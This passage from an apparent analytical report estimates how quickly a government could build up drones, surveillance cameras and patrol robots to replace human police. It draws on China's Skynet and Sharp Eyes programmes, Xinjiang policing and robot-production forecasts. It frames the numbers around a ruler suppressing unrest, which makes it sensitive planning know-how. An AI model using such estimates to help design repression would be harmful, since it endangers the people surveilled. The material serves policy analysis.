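| Ukraine, 2024 | 1.5 million | Contracts |
| Ukraine, 2024 | somewhat over 1 million | Deliveries |
| Ukraine, 2026 | 5 to 10 million a year | Official statements, which mix capacity and planned output |
| Russia, 2024 | over 1.5 million | Output, as claimed by President Putin |
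| Russia, January 2026 | about 400 a day | Long-range Shahed-type drones only, as estimated by Ukraine's commander-in-chief |
| United States, by February 2027 | just under 200,000 | Purchase |
| China | No reliable public figure | |

Ukrainian statements about drone production in 2026 range from 5 million to 10 million. The higher figure is probably production capacity. If orders cover the same share of capacity as in 2024, a capacity of 10 million would mean fewer than 4 million drones ordered. The share may well be higher now, since Ukraine's allies have been paying for more of its drones, but the 10 million figure should not be used as an estimate of drones built.

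Russia's numbers are harder to check. Vladimir Putin said that Russia made more than 1.5 million drones in 2024, but he had reasons to exaggerate. The estimate that Russia makes about 400 long-range drones a day, or nearly 150,000 a year, comes from its enemy, Ukraine. These drones are much larger than FPV drones and can fly more than a thousand kilometres, so a combined count of the two types would mean little.

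Ukraine's defence ministry said it was receiving about 200,000 FPV drones a month in early 2025. The American purchase would total about that many by February 2027.

China does not publish how many drones its armed forces buy. Its civilian industry is a better guide to how many it could build, since Ukraine and Russia both make their small drones largely from Chinese motors, batteries and electronics. China's aviation regulator had about 2.2 million drones on its register at the end of 2024. That figure is closer to a count of existing drones than any of the production figures, though it may include drones that no longer fly.

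### How little drone output becomes stock

An army at war uses up drones almost as fast as it gets them. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, found that about 90 percent of the drones Ukraine used between February and July 2022 were destroyed, and that a small quadcopter, a drone with four rotors, survived about three flights on average. In 2023, RUSI put Ukraine's losses at about 10,000 drones a month. Most of those were meant to be reused. The much larger numbers used since then are mainly first-person-view (FPV) drones, and in early 2025 RUSI estimated that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's FPV drones failed to reach their targets. Those that miss are usually lost too.

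If deliveries stay constant for long enough, the stock settles at a level that is easy to calculate:

**stock = deliveries per month × average number of months before a machine is used up or lost**

An army that receives 200,000 FPV drones a month receives 2.4 million a year. If it uses each drone within a month on average, it has at most about 200,000 at any time, or 8 percent of the year's deliveries. If it uses them within a week, it has about 50,000. These average times are assumptions, since neither army publishes its reserves, but probably few drones wait for months because units keep asking for more. By the same formula, a country that receives 1,000 patrol robots a month and keeps each one for five years ends up with 60,000.

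Losses matter even more for drones that watch an area. If each drone lasted three half-hour flights, as in 2022, it would provide an hour and a half of watching. Keeping one in the air day and night would take 16 new drones a day, or more than 5,800 a year.

Few people would shoot at drones over a city that the ruler controls, but the drones would still wear out from flying. Keeping one drone in the air around the clock takes 17,520 half-hour flights a year. Assuming each drone lasts for 1,000 flights, that requires 17 or 18 new drones a year, compared with the 3.75 that must be available at any one time. Watching 1,000 places this way would take a stock of 3,750 drones and more than 17,000 replacements a year. Cameras on poles would usually be a cheaper way to watch them.

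A government at peace can store most of the one-way drones it buys. The 200,000 that the United States is buying could last for years, apart from those used in training, whereas Ukraine at its early-2025 pace would have received that many in a month and used most of them. But stored batteries lose capacity, and new jamming equipment can make a drone's radio link useless before its first flight. A ruler who wanted a reserve of one-way drones against an uprising would have to keep renewing it, and the drones, like other ammunition, could not hold a post.

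## How long does it take to cover a country with cameras and other sensors?

Fixed cameras can watch a city more cheaply than drones, and some governments have been installing them for over twenty years. China started its nationwide programme in 2003, so we have actual dates for the spread of camera surveillance, but only forecasts for replacing the officers who patrol and make arrests.

### What officials mean by "covered"

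When Chinese officials announce that cameras cover a place, they usually mean its "key public areas", such as stations, schools, hospitals and busy junctions, not every street. Beijing's police declared 100 percent coverage in October 2015, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Every corner of Beijing covered by surveillance cameras, state media proudly announce* (2015). The number of cameras on the city's streets had grown 29 percent in the previous year.

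Officials in Shishan, a town in Guangdong province, defined full coverage as 100 cameras per square kilometre. They planned for 30 per square kilometre, or 30 percent coverage, which required about 9,900 cameras across 330.6 square kilometres. These figures come from *Cameras and Software*, part of an analysis of some 76,000 procurement notices by the online magazine ChinaFile. By Shishan's measure, Chicago's 30,000 government cameras gave it 50 percent coverage in 2018, and St. Louis had 2.5 percent.

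The share of places covered by cameras doesn't measure how many people the police can identify, or when. In Shawan, a county of just over 200,000 people in Xinjiang, in China's far west, planners in 2017 wanted 4,791 cameras, but only 70 with facial recognition, 50 of them in mosques, according to ChinaFile. On highways outside towns, they planned a camera checkpoint every 15 kilometres, so a driver could turn off between two of them. Darkness can also make identification harder. One buyer in Liaoning province asked for software that identified car models with 97 percent certainty by day and 93 percent at night.

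Recording, recognising and responding are separate steps. A camera records if somebody can look at the footage later. Recognising means that a viewer or a program links the picture to a name, a number plate or an offence. Responding means that an officer, or perhaps one day a robot, arrives in time to act. China's Party leadership wanted more than recording. In June 2018, its goal for rural areas was "full coverage, network sharing, real time availability, and full control", according to Chinascope's *China to Speed up “Sharp Eyes Surveillance Project” in Rural Regions*.

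### How long China took

China's Ministry of Public Security launched the Safe Cities programme in 2003, and Skynet grew out of it in 2005, according to ChinaFile's *The Surveillance Bureaucracy*. Smart Cities followed in 2012, and all three were for urban areas. In 2015, nine state and Party bodies started Sharp Eyes to extend the network to the countryside, aiming to cover all key public spaces by 2020. If it finished on time, covering the whole country took 17 years and the rural part took five. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says public reports don't show whether it did.

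Local figures give a better idea of speed. *广东再建96万个视频监控点* (Zhang and Guo, 2012) reported how many cameras Guangdong had installed and how many more it planned. Bitter Winter, a magazine critical of China's religious policy, reports that officials in Zhejiang province claimed to have covered 99.73 percent of key public areas. CSET describes a pilot in Pingyi, a county of about a million people, and ChinaFile describes purchases in Xiqiao, a town of about 300,000. The ratios below use rounded official populations.

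| Place | Period | Cameras | Per 1,000 people | Added per 1,000 people each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skynet, divided by China's whole population | 2005–2017 | 20 million | 14 | 1.2 |
| Guangdong, first phase | 2005–2010 | 1.1 million | 10.5 | 1.8 |
| Guangdong, second phase (planned) | 2012–2014 | 960,000 more | 9 | 3 |
| Zhejiang | 2003–2018 | 2.5 million | 44 | 3 |
| Pingyi county | 2013–2016 | 28,500 | about 28 | 7 to 10 |
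| Xiqiao town (planned) | 2006–2019 | 1,400 | 5 | 0.4 |

The Zhejiang figure may include devices that private owners installed, and the starting date assumes that the province began with the first national programme. To match Zhejiang's density, the example country of 50 million people would need 2.2 million cameras. Installing them would take 15 years at 3 per 1,000 people a year, or about five years at Pingyi's speed. Pingyi was a showcase, so a whole country would probably go more slowly.

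### How many cameras China has

National totals are much less reliable than these local counts, because they include different cameras and most of the recent ones are projections.

| Estimate | Cameras | Per 1,000 people | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| State media, 2017 | 20 million | 14 | Skynet |
| IHS Markit, for 2017 | 170 million | 122 | The whole network |
| IHS Markit, projection for 2021 | 540 million | 373 | 54 percent of a projected billion worldwide |
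| Higher estimate cited in 2022 | 626 million | 432 | Described as public cameras |
| Comparitech | 700 million | 494 | Described as Skynet |

The first two rows come from South China Morning Post's *China the most surveilled nation?*, which also reports that the research firm IHS Markit expected about 600 million cameras by 2020. Government spending made up 47.6 percent of sales in China's video surveillance industry in 2018, so a large share of the country's cameras must belong to shops, offices and housing estates. The next two rows come from Chinascope's *626 Million Surveillance Cameras Are All over China*.

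The largest estimate, 700 million cameras in China, is the least reliable. Comparitech's *The world's most surveilled cities* starts from IHS Markit's figure of a billion cameras worldwide and places 700 million of them in China, although IHS Markit projected 540 million there. Comparitech also assigns all 700 million to Skynet, 35 times the number state media reported. Counts for single cities can be even less reliable. According to Chinascope's *China's Surveillance State*, a widely shared figure of 15 million cameras in Shanghai comes from an account on X.

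The cameras that matter to a ruler are those whose pictures reach the police. Zhejiang's rate of 44 per 1,000 people is a reasonable high estimate for these cameras, and the example country's total of 2.2 million is based on it.

### Xinjiang after 2016

Shawan, in Xinjiang, had 484 cameras, or about 2.4 per 1,000 people, before its plan to install more. The plan called for about 24 per 1,000, roughly half of Zhejiang's density. Xinjiang stood out more for the number of people it hired to work alongside the equipment.

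Chen Quanguo became Xinjiang's Party secretary in August 2016. Within a year the region advertised 90,866 security jobs, 95 percent of them for assistant police, and set up an estimated 7,500 "convenience police stations", according to China Brief's *Chen Quanguo*. That is one station for about 3,100 people. Chen had taken five years to build some 700 such stations in Tibet. Xinjiang had advertised 17,352 security jobs over the three years from 2009 to 2011, according to written testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives (2018).

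Recruiters filled 70 percent of the assistant police posts in the samples that China Brief examined. At that rate, there would be about 64,000 new staff. In Hotan, in the south of the region, each station had six officers, who worked 12-hour shifts in two groups of three. Without relief, each officer would work 84 hours a week, and each post would have two people instead of the usual five. *Securitizing Xinjiang* (Zenz and Leibold, 2019) estimated that the region had 478 police per 100,000 people in 2017, compared with 212 in the country as a whole, according to the Uyghur Human Rights Project's *Policing East Turkistan*. The estimate excludes the People's Armed Police.

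China's most intensive surveillance system, in Xinjiang, more than doubled the number of enforcers, partly because it depended on checkpoints where people had to stop, show an identity card and be photographed. The checkpoints supplied the software with good photographs, but they also needed staff to turn people back.

### Sensors that people carry

Covering a country with cameras takes longer than using sensors people already own, such as phones. According to ChinaFile, several Chinese provinces bought "WiFi sniffers", boxes that pick up the identifying numbers of passing phones, and authorities can match those numbers with nearby camera footage. During the Covid-19 pandemic, local governments made people scan a code with their phones before entering a taxi, restaurant or bank. This took only months to set up because the phones and networks already existed. It worked because people needed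 to get in and staff at the door checked. Phone tracking can miss people planning a forbidden protest, since they can leave their phones at home.

### A country that bought its network

Most governments would buy this equipment abroad. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), an economics paper, reports 176 export deals by Chinese facial recognition firms.

Ecuador bought a national system before most of those deals. From 2011, the Chinese state company CEIEC and Huawei built ECU-911, which combines emergency call centres with cameras, and Chinese loans paid for much of it. Press reports in 2019 gave a total of about 4,300 cameras for some 17 million people, or 0.25 per 1,000. The 16 centres employed over 3,000 people, but in the capital, Quito, about 30 police officers had to check some 800 cameras. Ecuador didn't need its own camera industry to build this system, but after eight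 years it had only about a fortieth of the camera density that Guangdong had reached by the end of 2010, and too few officers to watch the cameras it had.

### Why factories are not the limit

Denain and Rivière put world output of camera components at about 7 billion a year. The example country's 2.2 million cameras would use 0.03 percent of that. Most of the components go into phones and cars, so the total overstates how many street cameras the industry could deliver. But output of finished surveillance cameras is also large. If the world really has a billion of them and each lasts ten years, makers must sell about 100 million a year just to replace them.

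The number of cameras needed can also be estimated from the area to be covered. If 40 million of the country's people live in towns with 4,000 people per square kilometre, those towns cover 10,000 square kilometres. They would need a million cameras to meet Shishan's standard for full coverage, less than half the number estimated from Zhejiang's density.

The cameras are also affordable. Yaodu, a town in Sichuan, budgeted 900,000 renminbi for 175 cameras with video analysis, or about $760 each, according to the Financial Times report *China overhauls world's biggest surveillance network with advanced AI* (Olcott, 2026). At that price, 2.2 million cameras would cost about $1.7 billion. Olcott also cites analysts' estimate that China spent 300 billion renminbi on its first generation of equipment and installation, which is about $1.6 billion when scaled down to 50 million people. The two totals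 are so close partly by luck, but both are well below the $3 billion a year that 150,000 police officers would cost at $20,000 each.

### What slows the work down

Installing cameras requires poles, electricity and a data link at every site. Xiqiao's plan for 300 facial recognition cameras included poles, lights and rented fibre-optic cable. If a crew of three can put up two cameras a day, 220 days a year, 1,000 such crews (3,000 workers) could install 2.2 million cameras in five years. These rates are invented, but even if they are three times too high, the job would take 9,000 workers, and any country large enough to need that many cameras has them.

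China took much longer because thousands of offices each had to plan, find money and hold a tender. ChinaFile found more than 8,500 state and Party agencies among the buyers in about 22,000 awarded contracts. Local governments paid for most of the equipment and bought it in waves as each national campaign reached them. A ruler who can order one national contract would save years, if the state can pay for it at once.

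Many places rent cameras instead of building their own systems. A Shanghai subdistrict sought to rent 804 road cameras in a 2026 tender, with networking and maintenance included, according to the Jiading District Government Procurement Center's *雪亮工程-路面视频监控租赁804路*. Connecting cameras over the mobile network avoids digging up streets to lay cable, but a high-definition camera continuously sends roughly 4 megabits per second, and a few dozen would use much of a mobile mast's capacity.

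**Storage** needs grow with the number of days that police keep footage. At 4 megabits per second, a camera fills about 43 gigabytes a day, or 1.3 terabytes in 30 days, the minimum retention period for a city-wide platform in Beijing. Storing 30 days of footage from 2.2 million cameras takes about 143,000 hard drives of 20 terabytes, before spares. Beijing wanted some footage kept for 90 days, and keeping all footage that long would triple the number of drives.

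**Joining the databases** has been harder than buying the disks. The central government called in 2015 for all cameras in key public areas to be on shared networks. In 2020, according to a ChinaFile analysis, no single database held the country's surveillance data, and a tracking system could lose its target at the county line. In 2026, 11 years after the order, police in the Changning district of Shanghai, one of China's richest cities, were still asking for bids on equipment to take in video from outside the force. According to the tender document, their existing network could not do this and shared too little with other government offices.

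**Upkeep** starts as soon as the first cameras are up. According to Zhang and Guo, a Guangdong police official admitted in 2012 that maintenance came late and that officers made little use of the footage. By 2026, cameras from the mid-2010s had been exposed to years of heat and damp. Some local governments had paid late or not at all. Hikvision, the largest Chinese camera maker, pulled out of five contracts in Xinjiang in 2024, and one person with direct knowledge told Olcott that it did so because of unpaid bills.

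If a camera lasts ten years and the example country installs 150,000 a year, the pace Guangdong planned for 2012 to 2014, the earlier formula for stock gives a maximum of 1.5 million cameras, or 30 per 1,000 people. To keep 2.2 million working, the country must replace 220,000 every year.

### Who watches the footage

Until recently, no state could employ nearly enough people to watch all its cameras. If one person can follow 25 cameras, 2.2 million cameras need 88,000 desks. With five people to staff each desk around the clock, that makes 440,000 staff, almost three times the number of police in the example country. Most cameras therefore only recorded. Pingyi tried to get around the problem by giving residents television boxes that showed the live pictures and had a button to call the police. Zhejiang had over 300,000 "grid workers", about one for every 190 people, who keep an eye on residents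 in small blocks of streets.

AI has changed the work of searching footage most. New Hikvision systems let an officer type a description such as "a woman wearing a red hat" and get the matching clips, while earlier ones could only search with a picture. Others raise an alarm when a crowd builds up or somebody enters a closed area. A Hikvision executive told Olcott that the police "no longer have to manually review footage". Nobody has independently published a measurement of the hours saved, and Hikvision has products to sell, but the claim is plausible because software now searches recordings well. Intelligence services elsewhere use similar tools. Schneier's *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance* quotes a European official who calls searching for behaviour instead of objects "the holy grail of surveillance".

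The upgrade is also quicker than the original roll-out, since a police force can keep its old cameras and replace only the servers behind them. China's public security minister ordered the modernisation in 2024. The 12 tenders that Olcott reviewed two years later had budgets of about 1 million to 10 million renminbi per district. The first installations were in dense city areas and around military and government buildings. New AI cameras can cost three times as much as older ones, so some authorities don't want to replace all their old cameras. Several companies selling AI tools to Chinese police also admitted that American export controls on chips had made their plans harder, according to The New York Times' *China's security state sells an AI dream*.

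Officers have to answer the alerts from software that recognises people. Suppose that 1 percent of the 2.2 million cameras check faces against a list of wanted people and that each sees 5,000 faces a day. That makes 110 million checks a day. If one in 10,000 gives a false match, there are 11,000 false alarms daily. Sending two officers to each for half an hour takes 11,000 hours of work a day, or about 2,300 officers on the payroll. At one false match in 100,000, it takes 230. A force of 150,000 can spare either number, though alarms about behaviour, such as a person pacing back and forth, are likely to be much more common and less precise. Real alarms can also need more than two officers, for example when 5,000 people are gathering in a square.

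### Did the cameras reduce unrest or police hiring?

Beraja and colleagues matched reports of local unrest in China with 28,023 contracts that public security agencies gave to facial recognition firms, mostly in the 2010s. Where unrest broke out, the local police bought more of this technology in the next quarter.

The places with the most unrest buy the most, which makes it hard to measure whether the purchases worked. Beraja and colleagues therefore used weather that makes protests more likely regardless of what police have bought. They found that such weather led to less unrest in places that already owned more AI. Where the stock of AI contracts was one standard deviation larger, the effect of the weather was about a quarter smaller. Where police had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras, it was about half as large. Cameras alone made no detectable difference, and neither did AI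 bought by other government offices, which counts against the idea that well-run places just have both more technology and less protest.

The result is only just distinguishable from chance in the simplest version of the test, though it gets firmer with some of the added controls. The unrest data come from news reports, which China censors, and the purchase data record contracts rather than working systems. Most of the unrest was local and small. In November 2022, crowds protested against Covid lockdowns in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities with very many cameras. Police sent large numbers of officers to clear the streets and afterwards traced many of the people who had been there. The technology seems better at deterring small protests and finding people later than at stopping a large crowd that has already formed.

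Beraja and colleagues also found that police departments hired significantly fewer people a year after buying AI, and assigned more of their recruits to desk jobs instead of patrols. The opposite happened in Xinjiang, but the main analysis leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments, which issued almost 40 percent of the contracts in Xinjiang. Lower hiring shrinks a force slowly. If 4 percent of the example country's 150,000 police leave each year, it normally hires 6,000 replacements. Hiring a quarter fewer would cut the force by 1,500 people, or 1 percent, a year.

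## How fast could output grow if a government made it a priority?

Factories already make far more cameras than one country needs, but robots that could patrol a street are scarce. Manufacturers were on course to ship about 54,000 humanoid robots in 2026, few of which could do police work. Even if the robots became good enough and a government was willing to spend whatever it took, output would rise only as fast as people could build the factories and parts.

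Denain and Rivière use two methods to estimate how fast output could grow. They look at how fast production grew when wars suddenly raised demand, and they work out what a robot factory needs and which parts would run out first. The second method gives lower estimates, mainly because of gearboxes.

### What wars did to production

The table shows how many times larger output became each year before and after six demand shocks (sudden, very large rises in orders), according to Denain and Rivière. The last column is calculated from their figures.

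| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 times | 2.8 times | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 times | 4.47 times | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 times | 1.91 times | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1 | 4.65 times | 5 months |
| FPV drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 times | 1.32 times | 30 months |
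| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1 | 1.7 times | 16 months |

A ruler would most like to repeat the growth in American fighter plane production. Output that grows 2.8-fold a year is 22 times as large after three years, whereas at the earlier rate it would have doubled. The US government achieved this growth by redirecting much of the economy. It stopped civilian car production in early 1942, and the car companies made aircraft, engines and tanks instead.

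American tank output grew faster still, but it was already growing 2.57-fold a year from a very small base. Humanoid robot production is in a similar position today. It doubled about every six months between 2022 and 2025, which is much easier with a few thousand robots than with a few hundred thousand. Although the Soviet Union was fighting for its survival, its tank output grew more slowly than America's, partly because it had to move factories east, out of reach of the German army.

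Most governments have no robot industry, so their closest precedent may be the synthetic rubber industry that the United States built during World War II. The country made almost no synthetic rubber before the war, which is why the growth rate looks so high. Even with huge sums of government money, building the industry took four years.

The growth figure for FPV drones, 1.32 times a year, looks wrong or at least mislabelled. It comes to only 2.3 times in three years, while Ukraine's army alone went from very few such drones to more than a million in 2024. The figure probably describes a wider drone market. Output of FPV drones passed 2 million a year even though it began in workshops rather than factories. Production of simple machines can grow this way when their parts are already on sale, but a patrol robot needs parts that are not on sale in such numbers.

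Shell production is the only case here in which governments at peace paid companies to expand. A shell is much simpler than a robot, yet output grew only 1.7-fold a year. A government that places large orders but leaves the rest of its industry alone should probably expect growth closer to that rate than to the growth of 1942.

Excluding rubber and drones, the shock multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. Denain and Rivière apply this to robots. Output of quadruped robots has been doubling every ten months, or growing by a factor of 2.3 a year. Multiplying that by 1.4 to 2.2 gives a yearly growth factor of 3.2 to 5.1, or a doubling time of roughly five to eight months. For robot arms, drones and wheeled robots, which have been growing more slowly, they get a doubling time of 10 to 16 months.

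Denain and Rivière say they don't know whether these figures are too high or too low. They may be too high because the list contains only cases where output grew, or too low because Denain and Rivière are imagining robots that can do most manual work, and demand for those could be larger than any war order. They also point out that wartime production dropped sharply once the orders stopped. A government that wanted only enough robots for its police would have to find other buyers afterwards or pay for idle factories.

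### How long a factory takes

This growth can't start until there is somewhere to build the robots. In China, Tesla was building trial cars in Shanghai eight months after breaking ground. Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is realistic there if money is unlimited, though 10 to 12 is usual. In most Western countries a new factory takes more than two years, but converting a car plant takes 6 to 10 months. Ford took 8 to 10 months to switch its plant in Louisville, Kentucky, from petrol to electric cars.

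Tesla has now converted a car line to build a humanoid robot, Optimus, at its plant in Fremont, California. The last Model S and Model X cars left the line in May 2026, and workers stripped it out in 46 days, according to Dnistran's *See How Tesla Tore Down The Model S Factory To Build Robots*. Tesla told shareholders in July that construction for Optimus had begun, and announced in October that production had started. The conversion took about five and a half months, slightly less than the fastest case Denain and Rivière expected.

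But that is only the time to the first robots. Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026) reports that Tesla lists the plant as in an "initial ramp" and has not said how many robots it has made. The first ones will collect training data inside the company. In October 2025, Tesla was planning a production line for a million robots by the end of 2026, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). Elon Musk's target is now 20,000 a week by the end of 2027, or about a million a year, so the goal has slipped by roughly a year. ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026) adds that he warned investors to expect slow growth and named reliability as a major problem.

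Musk had explained why on an earlier Tesla earnings call. An electric carmaker can buy wheels, mirrors and windscreens from existing suppliers, but Optimus had no suppliers, so Tesla had to create them or make the parts itself. Tesla is an experienced manufacturer that planned to invest more than $25 billion in 2026, though only some of that is for robots. A government with less manufacturing experience would probably find it harder.

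Floor space and staff are smaller problems. The American firm Agility Robotics has a 70,000-square-foot humanoid factory that it says will make 10,000 robots a year. Denain and Rivière assume 6,000, or about 0.09 robots per square foot a year, which is close to the figure for cars. At that rate, making the 75,000 robots that could at best replace the example country's police in one year would take about 830,000 square feet, little more than a quarter of the size of Ford's plant in Louisville. But this estimate is based on the company's target. The factory now makes 150 to 500 robots a year, and at that rate making 75,000 in a year would take 10 to 35 million square feet.

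Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would require 110 million square feet of factory space, 40,000 construction workers and 40,000 to 120,000 factory staff. Any large industrial country could find that many people, and most of the factory staff could train while the factories were being built.

### Gearboxes, screws and magnets

A humanoid robot has a motor at each major joint. Electric motors spin fast but with little turning force, so each one needs a reducer, a precision gearbox that lowers the speed and increases the force. A humanoid has 20 to 40 reducers, and they are the part closest to running short.

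Humanoid robots use three main kinds of reducer. Planetary reducers carry the heavy loads in joints such as the hip, cycloidal reducers are common in elbows, and strain wave reducers fit into tight spaces such as wrists. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and the typical robot in Denain and Rivière's calculation needs six, so there are enough for 500,000 humanoids a year. The roughly 2 million cycloidal reducers made each year would also be enough for 500,000, at four per robot, and strain wave reducers would be enough for a million.

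The table shows how many robots a year the world's present output of each part could supply if every single one went into robots.

| Part | What it does | Enough for humanoids | Enough for quadrupeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | Drive joints under heavy load | 500,000 | 750,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | Drive elbows and similar joints | 500,000 | – |
| Strain wave reducers | Drive small joints | 1,000,000 | 1,500,000 |
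| Torque sensors | Measure the force at a joint | 1,250,000 | 2,500,000 |
| High-resolution encoders | Measure the angle of a joint | 1,250,000 | 2,500,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | Turn rotation into a strong push | 1,500,000 | – |
| Servo motors | Move the joints | 4,545,000 | 10,000,000 |

The real limits are lower, because other industries need the same parts. Robotic factory arms use cycloidal and strain wave reducers, so a government that took the whole supply would also stop production of arms that could help build the robots. Humanoids and quadrupeds use the same reducers, so the world can't make both 500,000 humanoids and 750,000 quadrupeds.

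Denain and Rivière put the cap of 500,000 humanoids at 30 times 2025 output, but it is only about nine times the likely output of 2026. If output doubled every year after 2026, makers would reach the cap in a little over three years.

Reducer factories can expand. The parts must be accurate to a few thousandths of a millimetre, which is demanding but far easier than making computer chips, and Chinese firms are investing heavily. Denain and Rivière expect present plans to at least double output by 2028 and quadruple it by 2030. They think 10 to 30 times as much is plausible if demand surges, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. That would require many more machines for cutting and grinding gears, and Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, expects machine tools to be scarce at the start of any robot boom.

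Robot hands could make the shortage worse. Denain and Rivière's typical robot has simple hands, but Tesla's current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators (motors with their gearing) per hand. If most makers used similar hands, each robot might need three times as many reducers, or more. Denain and Rivière are not very worried, because warehouses and light factories don't need such hands and good software has often made up for simple grippers. Their reasoning doesn't apply to police work, because the cheap, simple robots whose output could reach 10 million a year may be unable to make arrests.

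Every motor also needs permanent magnets, and the limit on their supply is political. In a guest commentary for RUSI, *The Next China Shock Will Hit Defence*, Andreas Urbanski, a former Google and Airbus employee, writes that China makes 90 to 98 percent of the magnets in drone motors and robot joints. He adds that since 2025 it has been tightening export controls on rare earths, the metals used in these magnets. Delayed shipments nearly stopped production at German car suppliers and temporarily stopped Tesla's work on Optimus. Denain and Rivière have no row for magnets. That may be reasonable for the world as a whole, since China can supply them, but it leaves out a limit that could suddenly restrict production in any other country.

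### Output by the end of 2030

Denain and Rivière combine these limits in a scenario where a massive demand shock hits at the end of 2027. They assume factories will be making about 200,000 humanoids a year by then, which fits recent figures fairly well. Makers shipped humanoids at a rate of about 64,000 a year in the third quarter of 2026, and doubling every nine months would bring that rate to about 230,000 by the end of 2027.

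If wartime growth rates then applied for three years, the world would be making 10 to 30 million humanoids a year. The analysis of factories and parts gives a lower figure, because building capacity takes up much of 2028 and leaves only about two years of full-speed growth.

| Yearly rate at the end of 2030 | Clearly achievable | Plausible or ambitious | Needs unusual luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5 to 3 million | 5 to 10 million | above 15 million |
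| Quadrupeds | 2 to 5 million | 8 to 15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100 to 200 million | 300 to 500 million | 1 billion |

Drone output can grow faster because makers can start without special factories and can easily make more propellers, the part most likely to run short.

The table shows production rates at the end of each year, not totals for the year. If output doubles during 2030 and reaches a rate of 3 million a year in December, factories will have built only about 2.2 million that year.

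The dates also depend on when the shock comes. If robots that can do most manual work arrive in 2032 instead of 2027, everything happens about five years later, though the industry would be larger by then and could grow from a higher base. With either date, output would reach a few million humanoids a year about three years after the shock.

### Why other forecasts differ so much

Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* gives a far larger estimate, that converted car factories could make about a billion robots a year, perhaps in under five years. The world makes about 90 million cars a year at about 1,500 kilograms each, or 135 billion kilograms in total. If converted factories could produce half the weight of those cars in robots of about 80 kilograms each, they would make about 840 million a year, which Todd rounds to a billion.

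The calculation is based on weight, so it doesn't account for shortages of particular parts. At six per robot, a billion humanoids would need 6 billion planetary reducers, 2,000 times the number the world makes now. Batteries would also be a problem. Todd says Optimus uses about 0.3 kilowatts, so an eight-hour shift takes 2.4 kilowatt-hours. Batteries for a billion robots would store 2.4 billion kilowatt-hours, more than the world's yearly production of about 2 billion, most of which now goes into cars.

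Todd admits it could take much longer. He calculates that if car plants can't make robots, output would have to double every year for 17 years to grow from 10,000 robots a year to a billion. From the 2026 level, it would take about 14 years.

Readers of the post disagreed with him in both directions. One commented that the factory itself is rarely the bottleneck, because car plants depend on whole regions of suppliers. Robots also need precise joints that people still assemble by hand, and each machine takes time to calibrate. This reader expected the move from laboratory to mass production to take 20 years and compared robots to chip-making equipment that costs $3 million. The comparison seems too pessimistic, since Unitree already sells a small humanoid for around $13,500, but the point about suppliers matches Tesla's experience.

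Another reader expected production to reach a billion robots a year within about a year of superintelligent AI (AI far better than people at nearly everything), with the AI directing the whole effort and governments waiving their rules. Without such AI, the same reader thought a war-style effort would take about five years. If the world were already making a million humanoids a year when superintelligence arrived, output would have to double ten times in twelve months, or about every five weeks, to reach a billion a year. In the fastest wartime case, output took more than five months to double.

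Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, makes a more careful case for fast growth. He uses the US government's tables of what each industry buys from every other industry to estimate how fast output could grow if machines did all the work. Today, most output goes to consumers, partly because extra factories would have no workers to run them. If factories could also make the machines that run them, the economy could put most of its output into building more factories. Binder finds that, after several years of slower growth, physical output would double about every year, even with today's technology.

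The technical version, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, projects about 20 million robots at work by the fourth year and hundreds of millions by the eighth, if all machinery runs day and night. Robots are a small part of such an economy. Electricity grows most slowly, because power stations are expensive and already make up a large part of industry. Electricity output doubles in 2.4 years with no construction delays, or in about four years if building work takes about half a year. A sequel, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, adds shorter-lived equipment and better production methods and gets doubling times of four to eight months.

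In the model, reusing existing buildings and machines saves a few months at most. This doesn't contradict Todd, because factories in the model keep making everything people buy today, including cars, and the model measures electricity output rather than robot output. Todd's shortcut only works if a government or very high prices divert car plants from making cars.

Others expect energy and raw materials to stop growth much earlier. A commenter on *The Industrial Explosion*, a post about the same idea, argued that energy and material prices would soar as soon as robot factories started buying. Binder answers that mining makes up only about 1 percent of output, so even large cost increases would slow growth only a little. That holds for the whole economy over several years, but a shortage of one input, such as magnets, could stop robot production for months.

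The main sceptics have more doubts about the robots themselves than about factories' ability to make them. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, disagree about when AI could keep itself going without human labour. Lee expects 10 to 20 years to pass between a working prototype with human abilities and 100 million or a billion robots that are cheap and easy to repair. He gives the example of Starship, whose small delivery robots worked well when he saw them six years ago but are still not everywhere, although the company has grown a lot. Cotra thinks better software is the main thing missing and puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within ten years at more than half.

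In the same discussion, the interviewer Clara Collier summarises the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that human touch is so rich that engineers don't yet have sensors to record the data needed to train a robot hand. Some people reply that other sensors could stand in for touch, just as lidar, which measures distance with lasers, helps driverless cars compensate for seeing less well than people. Brooks's objection matters more to a ruler than to a warehouse owner, because arrests depend on touch.

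The forecasts start their clocks at different moments, and some count yearly output while others count robots in use.

| Forecast | Number of robots | The clock starts with | Do robots build robots? | Who manages the work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denain and Rivière | 1.5 to 10 million humanoids a year after three years | A huge rise in demand | No | People |
| Binder | Tens of millions within a few years | AI that can do all human work | Yes | AI |
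| Todd | About a billion a year in under five years | Robots that can do many physical jobs | Not in this estimate | People |
| Reader who replied to Todd | A billion a year within about one year | Superintelligent AI | Yes, in effect | AI |
| Lee | 100 million to a billion in use after 10 to 20 years | A working prototype with human abilities | No | People |

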